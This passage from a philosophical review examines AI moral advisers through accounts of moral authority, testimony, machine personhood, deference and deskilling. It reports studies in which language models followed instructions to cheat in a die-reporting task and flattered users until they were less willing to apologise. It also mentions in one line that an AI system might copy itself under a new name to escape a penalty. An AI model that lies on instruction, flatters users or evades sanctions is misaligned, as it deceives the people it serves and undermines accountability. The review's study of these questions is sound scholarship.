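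He asks readers to compare three cases. In the first, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma. Zack is a moral philosopher who has argued throughout his career for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his family first. If Adam lets him die, his organs will save three people. If the doctors do all they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps easily that night. In the second case, Brian uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage. In the third, Charles takes his car to a garage and accepts the engineer's diagnosis.

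Brian and Charles seem sensible, and Adam seems foolish. According to Sparrow, this is because anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, and if it turned out wrong, Brian could console himself that he had relied on good advice. Adam can't, because if he comes to think that he should have saved his father, his remorse will be about what he himself did. Sparrow adds that thinking about whether to let a father die can be deep or shallow, compassionate or mean, whereas calculating compound interest can't. Following Gaita, he holds that shallowness in moral thinking is a way of being wrong rather than a cause of wrong answers. If that is true, Adam could make the same choice as a wiser son and still go wrong.

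Adam may look bad partly because the example makes him lazy. If he had asked a hospital chaplain, done what she said and gone happily to bed, he would look almost as bad. Sparrow agrees that no adviser, human or otherwise, can relieve Adam of responsibility. His case against machine advisers in particular therefore rests on his account of moral authority.

According to Sparrow, people are right to listen to some speakers on a moral matter but have little to learn from others who say the same thing. Adam can learn from a woman who once had to decide whether to let her father die, because her experience gives her words weight and her face and voice help him judge whether she is serious. The same sentiment can be profound when she expresses it but banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have not lived such lives, and they have no faces expressive enough to show whether their seriousness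 is real or imitated. Sparrow concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that at most it can advise people as a book does.

The "force" of a moral claim can mean several things, and a speaker's life affects some of them more than others. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in print and enslaved more than six hundred people over his lifetime. That made it absurd for him to reproach other slaveholders, but it didn't make his condemnation false. Sparrow thinks that moral questions have right answers that don't depend on anyone's approval, so he can't mean that an adviser's life makes the advice true. His argument is more convincing about who can reproach or console someone, and about how much weight to give advice that the listener can't assess.

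Sparrow's emphasis on faces is also harder to accept than his emphasis on lives. Letters from prisoners have moved people who never met the writers, though those readers relied on somebody having lived through what the letters describe. A chatbot could tell Adam what hundreds of bereaved sons and daughters have written about choices like his, and this might help him more than talking to the chaplain. Sparrow could accept that, since he allows that books help people think, and the chatbot would only be passing on what the bereaved had to say.

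### The testimony gap

With his colleague Gene Flenady, Sparrow has since extended the argument to claims of every kind. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action. A person who asserts that the house is on fire takes responsibility for defending the claim and for acting as if it were true. A two-year-old who cheerfully announces it and goes on playing has not really made the claim, because she doesn't grasp what follows from it. The argument then runs:

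1. To assert something is to make oneself answerable for it.
2. Machines can't be answerable for anything.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if some person vouches for it.

Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light meter. But the parrot has not told her so, and she can't ask it for reasons. Sparrow and Flenady think AI systems are like the parrot in this respect. People fail to notice this because a manufacturer, a regulator or a colleague has usually vouched for the machine. The community decides who is entitled to vouch. It may consider a person's record and professional standing, and it can later change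 its mind. Someone who vouches for a machine and answers every challenge with "the machine said so" is offering an excuse instead of a justification.

This makes the contrast between Brian and Adam less simple than it looked. In Sparrow's original cases, each man had someone who could vouch for his app. An accountant recommended the mortgage app to Brian, and a friend who studies AI and ethics told Adam about the moral one. The accountant can check the mortgage app against sums she knows how to do. Adam's friend can check whether his app reproduces what ethicists say, but this doesn't establish whether the ethicists are right. Anyone who vouches for a machine's moral verdicts has to rely partly on their own moral judgement.

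The argument depends heavily on its second premise. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by appealing to a near-consensus among writers on AI ethics, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) reaches the same conclusion even though it defines agents only by what they can do. But Brandom's philosophy can also support the opposite view. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system can have a place among reasoners if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Chatbots already give reasons, answer objections and withdraw claims. Sparrow and Flenady respond to such evidence by noting that ChatGPT can state that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light, or be held responsible for failing to. The point about stopping is weak, since other AI systems drive cars and do stop at red lights. Their point about responsibility is much stronger, because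 a chatbot that gives false evidence about a patient has no reputation of its own to lose among its colleagues and no licence that a medical board can take away.

Besides worrying about unreliable information, Sparrow and Flenady argue in *On not being a robot* that people become rational agents partly through others' recognition, which machines can't supply. A teenager learns that her opinions count when people take the trouble to disagree with her. If she tries them out only on a chatbot, she may get better objections, but on this view nobody has treated her as someone who must answer for what she thinks. That would be a serious loss if she used chatbots instead of arguing with people, but hardly a loss if she used them to prepare for those arguments.

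### Answering for a machine's verdict

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023), Dane Leigh Gogoshin, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, changes Sparrow's story about Adam to get a different reaction. In this version, an AI system called Hal has spent long enough with Adam to predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is running out, and tossing a coin seems flippant. He asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, because he knew his father best and Hal knows him best. He knows that he will have to live with the decision. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam deserves no criticism, and that he remains responsible whether his adviser is a machine or a person.

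This does weaken Sparrow's example, because it shows that an adviser's usefulness can come from knowing the person who needs advice. Gogoshin also points out that someone can take an important moral message on a tea towel seriously without knowing who put it there. But if Adam asks why he should let his father die, Hal's best answer can't be that Adam was going to choose it anyway. It has to mention something about Zack, such as what he used to say about living with a disability. For similar reasons, doctors ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Hal would help most by reminding Adam of considerations that he could recognise as good ones, which is closer to advice than to deference. Gogoshin admits that the case doesn't show that an AI system can be an ethical expert.

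She also questions Sparrow's view that a moral agent has to feel remorse. Remorse makes people reform and gives others a reason to trust them, but something else might do both in a machine. A system that reliably noticed harm and stopped causing it could be safer than a remorseful man who keeps drinking. It would be trustworthy in that sense, but the woman at the hospital would still have nobody to forgive.

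A simpler reply to Sparrow leaves machines out of the moral community and makes the people who use them answer for their output. Managers at the machine hospital could adopt the system's ventilator rules, defend them to patients, accept blame if they turned out badly and change them when someone found a fault. People already answer for things they did not work out themselves. A minister defends a policy that civil servants wrote, and an editor answers for an article by someone else. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, a machine's output can count as a reason only once a person answers for it in this way.

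This reply is a good one when the person who answers for the verdict can give reasons for it as well as take the blame. Suppose a patient asks a manager why the hospital prefers a lottery to first come, first served. If the manager can explain that people who live far away would otherwise be at a disadvantage, it hardly matters that he learned this from a machine. If he can say only that the system is usually right and that he will resign if it isn't, he has offered to take the blame but hasn't answered her question. The reply also assumes that the person had a real choice about the verdict. A junior nurse who must countersign four hundred recommendations a day can't examine them all, and making her responsible may protect the managers more than the patients. If delegation weakens people's skill in moral judgement, there may also be fewer managers over time who can explain anything.

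### Making machines answerable

A society could instead try to make machines answerable directly. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the pragmatism of their work on moral disagreement to personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems. A society could confer some of these without others, so it could subject an AI system to sanctions without giving it a vote, and without first settling whether it was conscious.

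Leibo and colleagues give two precedents for granting legal status to something that isn't human. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it has caused, which helps people recover what they are owed when its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017, after a struggle of more than a hundred years, New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. That status protects what people owe to the river. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it harmed someone, a court could treat it like the ship and seize its money or suspend its right to operate. They suggest that such systems might have to register and hold insurance. They also note that a system could try to copy itself under a new name to escape a penalty, so registration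 would have to make a new identity hard to get.

This could close many responsibility gaps in the legal sense. If a registered system had withdrawn the ventilator without notice, its insurance could compensate the family and its operators could retrain it. But a court that arrests a ship takes the objective attitude towards it and doesn't reproach it. As pragmatists, Leibo and colleagues would ask whether that difference matters in practice, and there is some evidence that it does. Charles Vincent and colleagues' *Why do people sue doctors?* (1994) surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. Many wanted an explanation, or wanted somebody to admit what had happened, as well as compensation. A fund can't provide an explanation or an admission, though its managers could.

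Others object to conferring the status at all. When the European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for some robots in 2017, hundreds of experts on AI and robotics signed an open letter against it on technical, ethical and legal grounds, as *Tool or Colleague* recounts. A company could use the status to shift blame onto its machine. Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with cases where nobody can find an owner, but a status designed for those cases might tempt owners to make themselves hard to find.

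Slavery is as awkward for this account of personhood as it was for their account of norms. In the 1780s, British colonies denied enslaved people most of the rights in the bundle, yet punished them for crimes. If personhood is whatever a community confers, it is hard to say what the colonists got wrong.

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, uses slavery to make a similar point in his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025). He distinguishes two ways to decide who is a moral agent. A capacities-first approach lists what an agent needs, such as rationality, autonomy and consciousness, and checks who has it. A practice-first approach starts from a particular setting, such as a friendship or a workplace, and counts anyone who responds to its expectations and demands as an agent. The practice-first approach fits ordinary life, where people seldom check anyone's capacities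 before they complain, but it can exclude people whom others in a practice unjustly ignore. It could also include a companion robot whose owner scolds and forgives it, even if the robot understands nothing.

Stenseke tells a story about two robots in a small town. SentiBot knocks over a display of artwork, blushes and says in a trembling voice that it is mortified. ContraX miscalculates the budget, leaves the education fund short and calmly accepts full responsibility. The townspeople can't agree which is the real moral agent. A teenager suspects that SentiBot is pretending, and a psychologist asks him what proof there is, beyond his behaviour, that he isn't pretending too. Her question is fair, but it concerns only what the robots feel. It is also unclear what ContraX has accepted, since it seems to lose nothing by taking responsibility and the town will correct the error whatever it says.

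Stenseke proposes that capacities and practices shape each other. Children learn to answer for themselves partly because adults hold them to account before they are fully able to, and adults change what they demand as children grow. He thinks dealings between people and machines are not yet stable and regular enough to produce substantial norms of this kind. They might become so. If an AI system remembered its promises for years, kept them even when that was difficult and changed its conduct when people objected, treating its apology as mere output would start to seem perverse. Darwall would still ask whether it recognised anyone's authority to object or had only learned to behave as if it did, and no one has a settled test for that. Stenseke also suggests that people and machines might develop relationships that don't imitate human ones, in which case apology may be the wrong thing to look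 for.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegating a task may make it easier for people to avoid answering for how it gets done. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for higher reports. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine do it, which they instructed by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

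About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules and between 12% and 16% when they set it a goal. Cheating rose when people could get the machine to lie without telling it to, whether or not they had chosen to delegate. If someone writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", others can confront him with that instruction, but if he only moves a dial towards profit, he can tell himself and anyone who asks that he never told the machine to lie.

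The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for large language models. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions called for full cheating in the die task, the models complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently.

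These experiments concern delegated tasks, so they don't show that people who ask a machine for moral advice become less honest. The stakes were a small bonus, and there was no identifiable victim who might complain later. But the experiments do illustrate Walker's point that arrangements for dividing work also divide blame. A human agent who refuses to lie immediately holds the person who gave the instruction to account. A compliant machine removes that check, though it can keep an exact record of where the dial was set, which a human accomplice would probably not do.

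### Flattery and the unfinished quarrel

Machines can also affect whether people answer for what they have done. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared eleven AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves in it, and read a response that either took their side or did not. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to flatter them or not to.

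Flattery made participants more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. That willingness was roughly 28% lower in the imagined quarrels and 10% lower in the real ones. Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that its responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may help explain the effect, but the researchers did not test it separately.

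If the doctor had consulted such a chatbot before the woman came to see him, he might have arrived convinced that the emergency excused him completely. He might then have heard her remark about the nurse as an attack on a conclusion he had already reached, and not stopped to think about it. A loyal friend could have had the same effect. But a friend who worked on the ward might have known the woman and had to face her later.

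The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, so they are evidence against flattery rather than against asking machines about quarrels. The less flattering chatbot more often brought up the other person's side, which some people may not hear from anyone else. The experiments also measured what people intended to do straight after reading or chatting, and some may later have acted differently, whether they had meant to apologise or refused to. The researchers didn't hear from the other people in the real quarrels, so they can't tell how many of the apologies that flattery discouraged were owed.

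## Deliberation as the exercise of moral understanding and character

Suppose the doctor who forgot to ring the dying man's daughter had asked a chatbot what to do, and it had told him, without flattery, to apologise. He does so because the chatbot said he should. Apologising is the right thing to do, but when she asks what exactly he is sorry for, he can't tell her. Many philosophers think that a person in this position lacks something important, however good the advice was. If they are right, two communities could treat everyone in exactly the same way even though far fewer people in one of them understood why.

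### Taking a moral view on trust

People take most of what they know on trust. Most people who believe that Jupiter has moons have never looked for them, and nobody thinks less of them for believing an astronomer. Moral beliefs seem different. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Philosophers call this moral deference.

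If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why an act is wrong consists of the abilities to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor can't tell whether eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, because they die, or because cattle warm the planet. She therefore can't work out whether it is wrong to eat oysters, or a deer that a lorry has killed, and has to ask her friend again.

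So far this is a practical drawback, which an always-available machine would largely remove. Hills thinks more is at stake, because understanding is part of good character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas other people merely have access to one. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, she and Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, also argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, the kind for which a person deserves credit. A man who returns a lost wallet because his chatbot told him to has done the right thing, but he was moved by the chatbot's verdict, not the owner's need. Denying him credit seems harsh if he asked because he badly wanted to do right. He deserves some credit for caring about being good, though the owner might have preferred that he act out of concern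 for her.

McGrath also sees a puzzle here for moral realists. If some moral facts are hard to see, some people are presumably better at seeing them, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to geographers. If it isn't, perhaps there are no such facts. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) discusses several explanations of why moral deference seems odd. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Or testimony may pass on moral knowledge, but people still have reason to seek understanding instead or to protect their characters. If the explanation lies in understanding or character, a realist can agree that Eleanor has gone wrong and still hold that the moral facts are unchanged.

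### The case for deferring

Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people constantly ask for moral advice and are often right to take it. A woman who is furious with her brother may ask a calmer friend whether it would be fair to demand that he repay a loan this month. She knows anger distorts her judgement, so the responsible thing is to trust her friend's.

Sliwa (*Ethics*, 2017) also argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow. She thinks moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters to it. A nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients may see at once that a family needs another hour, but explain it badly. She would do poorly on Hills's list, while a chatbot that explained itself fluently might do well. If Sliwa is right, some people lack experience that even an excellent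 explanation from a machine may not replace.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about deference but argues that morality sometimes requires it. Other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and deferring to a moral expert can be the way to do so. Suppose a doctor would wrongly withdraw a ventilator in 15 cases out of 100 and a machine in only 5. If she insists on judging for herself to become a wiser doctor, she will wrongly withdraw it from ten more patients in every 100.

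The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) takes the milder view that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, because ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't by itself give anyone understanding. Eleanor could believe her friend today, stop buying meat and work out the reasons over the next year, although she may not bother once she has the answer.

Enoch's argument applies only when people can recognise the expert. He gives the example of a friend who tends to oppose their country's wars from the start, while Enoch supports them at first and later changes his mind. Enoch has reason to trust this friend about the next war because, by Enoch's own later judgement, the friend has usually been right. People could keep a similar record for a machine by noting each disagreement and judging it again after a year. But a persuasive machine would do well on this test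 whether or not it was right, since it might have changed their minds itself.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai explain in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that Iskra Fileva objects to moral deference because of what people owe to others. She thinks that members of a community govern its morality together, so anyone who never uses their own judgement is free-riding on those who do. One person deferring, as Eleanor does, causes little harm. But priests, philosophers and parents make mistakes, and if everybody defers to them, nobody will notice. Enoch's doctor should perhaps still defer tonight, but Fileva would want her to be able to tell when the machine gets a later case wrong.

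### Making and acting

Deference concerns what people believe, but Aristotle's distinction between making something (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*) concerns what they do. A chair is good if it is sturdy and comfortable, whatever the carpenter's state of mind. But according to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, people act generously only if they know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and do it from a settled character. Aristotle compares the virtues with literacy. A pupil can produce a correct sentence by luck, or because someone told him what to put, without yet being able to write.

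Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use this distinction to argue against moral machines. Someone who gives money to the poor may be acting generously or seeking publicity, even if the amount is the same. Sison and Redín classify computers as instruments of making, which people judge by their output. On this view, a machine's verdict is a product, like the chair. Even if the verdict is flawless, someone still has to act on it, and whether that person acts well depends on knowledge and motives that the verdict doesn't supply.

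Much of the work at the machine hospital is easy to sort into products and acts. An estimate of a patient's chances is a product. Telling a family that their father has lost the lottery is an act, which a doctor can do kindly or coldly with the same words. The ventilator rules are harder to place. Their text is a product, and it is the same at both hospitals. But Aristotle counted lawmaking as an exercise of practical wisdom, the virtue of judging well what to do, so he would have asked how the managers came to adopt the rules. The managers would have shown some wisdom if they turned to the machine because they cared about patients and knew how badly they themselves reasoned about such things, but not if they did it to finish work early.

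Sison and Redín also argue that no machine can be a moral agent, because it has no desires, can't choose its own ends and only follows its algorithm. The last point proves little, since a neurologist could say something similar about a brain.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that people have strong reasons to build artificial moral agents, systems that make ethical judgements and act on them without human input at the time, whether or not they are conscious. They argue that making machines safe is not enough, because a machine may have to choose whose safety comes first, or weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse medicine. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm also wouldn't pull someone out of a river. In another example, a car can either swerve into a tree and kill its occupant or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would have no time to think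 and would act on instinct, but a machine might have time to weigh the considerations.

Aristotelians should find this example less threatening than it sounds. A driver who swerves by reflex hasn't exercised practical wisdom, so nobody loses a chance to act well when the car decides. Sison and Redín reply that machines face such dilemmas only because people choose to put them in charge. That is true, but it is a poor reason to keep self-driving cars off the road if they would save thousands of lives. Formosa and Ryan call it "morally perverse" to refuse to create better moral decision-makers just so people can keep making worse choices. But unlike the driver, people usually have time to think about their decisions, and when they hand those decisions to machines, they lose practice at making them.

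### Losing the skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, worked out what might follow in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Virtues such as honesty and compassion grow out of moral skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation and judging how to respond.
2. People develop and keep these skills only through repeated practice in the right conditions.
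3. Machines that take over moral tasks reduce the practice.
4. So people's moral skills may weaken, and fewer people may develop the virtues.

Vallor thinks that moral skills are different from other skills because they are valuable in themselves, and that people would be "diminished as creatures" if they couldn't act justly and compassionately without machines. People often lose other skills and seldom regret it. Landes and colleagues cite research that links habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory, but someone who loses her sense of direction and saves an hour a week may still be better off.

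In practice, people have to notice a moral question before they can ask a machine about it. A doctor who no longer notices that a patient's relatives are frightened won't ask how to treat them, even if the machine would have given her good advice. A system that listened to every conversation on the ward could alert her to their fear, but she would then be delegating the task of noticing as well as the deliberation.

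In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagined a service that answers any moral question correctly. Its users would behave well, but their feelings and habits might not match their moral judgments. A man who became a vegan on the service's advice might have no sympathy for animals. Landes and colleagues point out that people who lose access to an adviser of this kind are no better than before they started using it.

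Formosa and Ryan accept that deskilling is a serious worry, but they think it is a reason to use moral machines carefully rather than never to build them. They argue that a single machine in a laboratory would not deskill anyone. Even if such machines were common, people could still practise by making decisions about their relationships, how to live and how to vote, and could encounter difficult cases in novels and video games. Sison and Redín ask why, if the machines are so beneficial, anyone should limit them to certain people or areas, and who would decide. If it is perverse to insist on making inferior choices when driving, it seems just as perverse when voting, so Formosa and Ryan need a further reason to leave voting to people, which Vallor's argument could supply.

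### Advisers that ask questions

Vallor's title also mentions upskilling, and some philosophers hope to design advisers that improve their users' moral judgement. Landes and colleagues start from two ways Sonja could learn from Rahij that it is raining. If he tells her, her belief rests on his word, but if he points at the window, she sees for herself. They call an adviser that works in the first way an authority machine and one that works in the second an inspiration machine. An inspiration machine needn't be reliable. In another example, Rahij jokes whenever Sonja, a biologist, has a new paper that she has messed up her statistics. On one occasion the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that she has.

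Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser works from its user's own values, but Landes and colleagues still count it as an authority machine. They think it may even encourage deference, because people tend to believe their values are better than other people's and so will see little reason to question advice that follows from them. They prefer the Socratic assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). It supplies facts, points out vague words, contradictions and likely biases, and suggests how people might carry out what they decide, but it has no preset values and gives no verdicts. Its sample questions include "What do you mean with this word?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" If a doctor told it that withdrawing a ventilator tonight was only fair, she would have to say what she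 meant by "fair" and whether she had applied the same standard to last week's patient.

A machine can ask questions without being a Socratic adviser. If it asks "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", most people will know that pizza is the expected answer. A plain assertion can also prompt reflection if the user treats it as something to argue with. Landes and colleagues conclude that designers have to influence users' attitude to the machine, so that users respect it enough to think about its questions but not so much that they look for the expected answer. Adding reasons to a verdict probably won't achieve this, given the earlier finding that people accepted advice about as readily without reasons as with them.

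It is also unclear whether the assistant would improve people in the way that Landes and colleagues want. They define moral enhancement as improving people's motives, for example by making them more willing to make sacrifices for others, whereas Lara and Deckers's assistant mainly trains reasoning. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was wrong, but on the whole behaved no better. An assistant that kept exposing its users' contradictions would also have to compete with flattering chatbots, which people tend to rate more highly.

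People can also practise moral judgement together. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, describe group exercises for people who oversee AI, which draw on how early monastic communities made decisions. They tried the exercises in 2024 with a company, a team of AI researchers and a group of students. Each participant studied an AI application alone, picked the risk that seemed most serious and one recommendation, and wrote a few lines about them. The group then sat in a circle, and each person read their notes aloud without comment while the others wrote down what they heard. Finally, everyone read out someone else's recommendation that they found particularly relevant. This process makes people judge for themselves before they hear what anyone else thinks. However, a few such sessions might not make up for a year of following a machine's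 recommendations.

### Sound decisions that add up badly

In *The Death of Judgment?* (November 2026), Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that people can lose their judgement without being lazy or gullible. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. Deferring to it is often rational. But over a whole career, and in institutions that ask for reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation, deference may erode the abilities that human control depends on. Kant thought people depended on others' guidance because they lacked courage, and he urged them to use their own understanding. Smith thinks that urging won't help here, because the dependence comes from a series of decisions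 that were each sound.

Suppose a doctor makes the right decision about withdrawing ventilators 80% of the time, and a machine does so 90% of the time. Each time she defers to the machine, her patient's chance of a right decision rises by at least ten percentage points, while her own accuracy falls by a hundredth of a point, which she doesn't notice. After a thousand deferrals, she would be right only 70% of the time on her own. No patient is worse off as long as the machine works and nobody needs her to check it. But if it starts making wrong decisions about patients who take a new drug, she may no longer be able to spot the mistakes, even though she had a good reason to defer each time.

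Smith gives two grounds for preserving human judgement. When people decide their own affairs, taking part has a value they can weigh for themselves. When an official decides for others, the people affected have a claim to a decision by someone who can answer for it. A judge can't waive that claim, because it belongs to the litigant. If she uses a machine's analysis, she must therefore make it her own and not merely sign it, which presumably requires enough judgement that she could have rejected it. On this view, Eleanor may leave her diet to a machine, but a doctor may not simply let one decide about a stranger's ventilator.

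Enoch's argument supports almost the opposite conclusion, since the case for deferring seems most urgent when someone else will suffer from a mistake. A doctor who understands and accepts the machine's reasons before following it can satisfy both arguments. It is hard to satisfy both when she can't understand its reasons but it is still more likely than she is to be right. Smith's patient has a claim to a decision that someone can answer for, but might well prefer whichever decision is correct.

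Smith also warns that a system that prepares the file can settle which questions come up before anyone exercises judgement, and that reviewers can't detect this by looking at results. A chatbot's list of considerations could have this effect on the nurse who was deciding what to tell a family. Smith treats preserving judgement as a problem of institutional design. A hospital could, for example, ask doctors for their reasons whether or not they agree with the machine. He expects the benefits of preserving judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve, which would make such a rule easy to cut.

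### What the evidence covers

To observe moral deskilling directly, researchers would have to test people's moral judgement, let some of them rely on a machine for a few years, and test everyone again without it. No such study seems to exist yet, and it would be hard to run, partly because researchers would need an agreed way to score moral judgement.

The most direct evidence available shows what people delegate to machines but doesn't establish what they lose by doing so. *Who's in Charge?*, the study that described users asking a chatbot "am I wrong", came largely from Anthropic and examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk of distorting people's picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though these were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some contained definitive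 moral verdicts on people who weren't there to give their side, or complete personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Conversations that carried a risk of distortion became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others.

One in a thousand is a low rate, but it adds up to many conversations when millions of people use a chatbot. But the researchers mostly measured a risk within a conversation, and they didn't test whether anyone's judgment was worse afterwards. A woman who sends her sister a message that Claude wrote may already have been bad at writing such messages for years.

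There is evidence of lost skill in medicine, but in a task that has little to do with morality. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied nineteen experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that flags possible growths in the bowel, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

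If the fall was due to the AI system, a skill that doctors had built up over thousands of examinations weakened within months. That should make people less confident that moral skills are too ingrained to fade. But spotting a growth is a narrow visual task, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor found. People also use moral judgement at home, at work and in quarrels, so they would have to delegate a great deal before they had too little practice.

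### A moral machine that drives out cooperators

Smith worries that people could rely on a machine until they lose the skill to oversee it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a somewhat similar process in a mathematical model, in which a community loses people willing to cooperate rather than a skill.

Ao and Wu don't discuss hospitals, but their model can be told as a story about them. Hospital managers meet in random pairs to pool spare ventilators. Each can cooperate by declaring all their spares, or defect by hiding them. With the numbers that Ao and Wu use as an illustration, a manager's material payoffs are:

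| | The other declares | The other hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager declares** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Manager hides** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each manager gets a higher payoff by hiding, whatever the other does, but both do better if both declare than if both hide. Selfish managers care only about these payoffs, so they always hide. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit, b = 3, when both declare, which makes that outcome worth 6 to them. They prefer to declare if the other manager does, but they don't want to be cheated.

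If a conditional cooperator thinks that the other manager will declare with probability p, declaring is worth 6p to her and hiding is worth 5p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half. In general, the threshold is:

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = (1 − 0) / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2

Managers can't see one another's preferences. If a third of them are conditional cooperators, nobody can expect more than a third of the others to declare. That is below the threshold, so everyone hides and earns 1.

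Now suppose each manager chooses an AI agent to act for them, and each side can see which kind the other has chosen. An unconstrained agent can declare or hide, but a "moral" agent can only declare. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral agent knows that it will declare, so she declares too. If nobody else has adopted a moral agent, a cooperator who adopts one gains 5 when she meets another cooperator (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 when she meets a selfish manager (0 instead of 1). If x is the share of cooperators among managers, adopting pays when 5x is greater than 1 − x. The cutoff is therefore:

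x = (P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1 / 6

A third is above this cutoff, so some cooperators (60% with these numbers) adopt the moral agent. The others keep an unconstrained agent, which lets them cooperate with adopters and protect themselves from everyone else. On average, adopters earn a material payoff of 1, the other cooperators 1.4 and selfish managers 1.8. Selfish managers earn the most because they can hide their ventilators from moral agents, which always declare theirs. No group earns less than before, and some managers now cooperate, whereas none did before.

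Ao and Wu then assume that the types of people who earn more become more common over time, as they might if new managers copied the most successful ones. Selfish managers earn the most, so the share of cooperators falls. When that share reaches a quarter, only 40% of cooperators use the moral agent. As it approaches a sixth, adoption falls to zero and everyone goes back to hiding. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating" because it leaves the people who want it open to exploitation and so reduces their number. Without it, everyone would have kept earning 1, so neither type would have had an advantage and a third of managers would still have been willing to cooperate.

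Imperfect technology moves the cutoff. If managers can identify each other's agents only 80% of the time, commitment is less useful, so cooperators stop adopting sooner, when their share has fallen to about 21%. If the moral agent fails to bind its user 5% of the time, adopting becomes slightly more attractive, and cooperators' share falls to about 16%.

The result can change if either manager can walk away after seeing the other's agent and receive a payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, everyone adopts a moral agent and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Even selfish managers adopt one, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns 3, and the share of cooperators stops falling. But in other equilibria selfish managers still do better, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium a community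 would reach.

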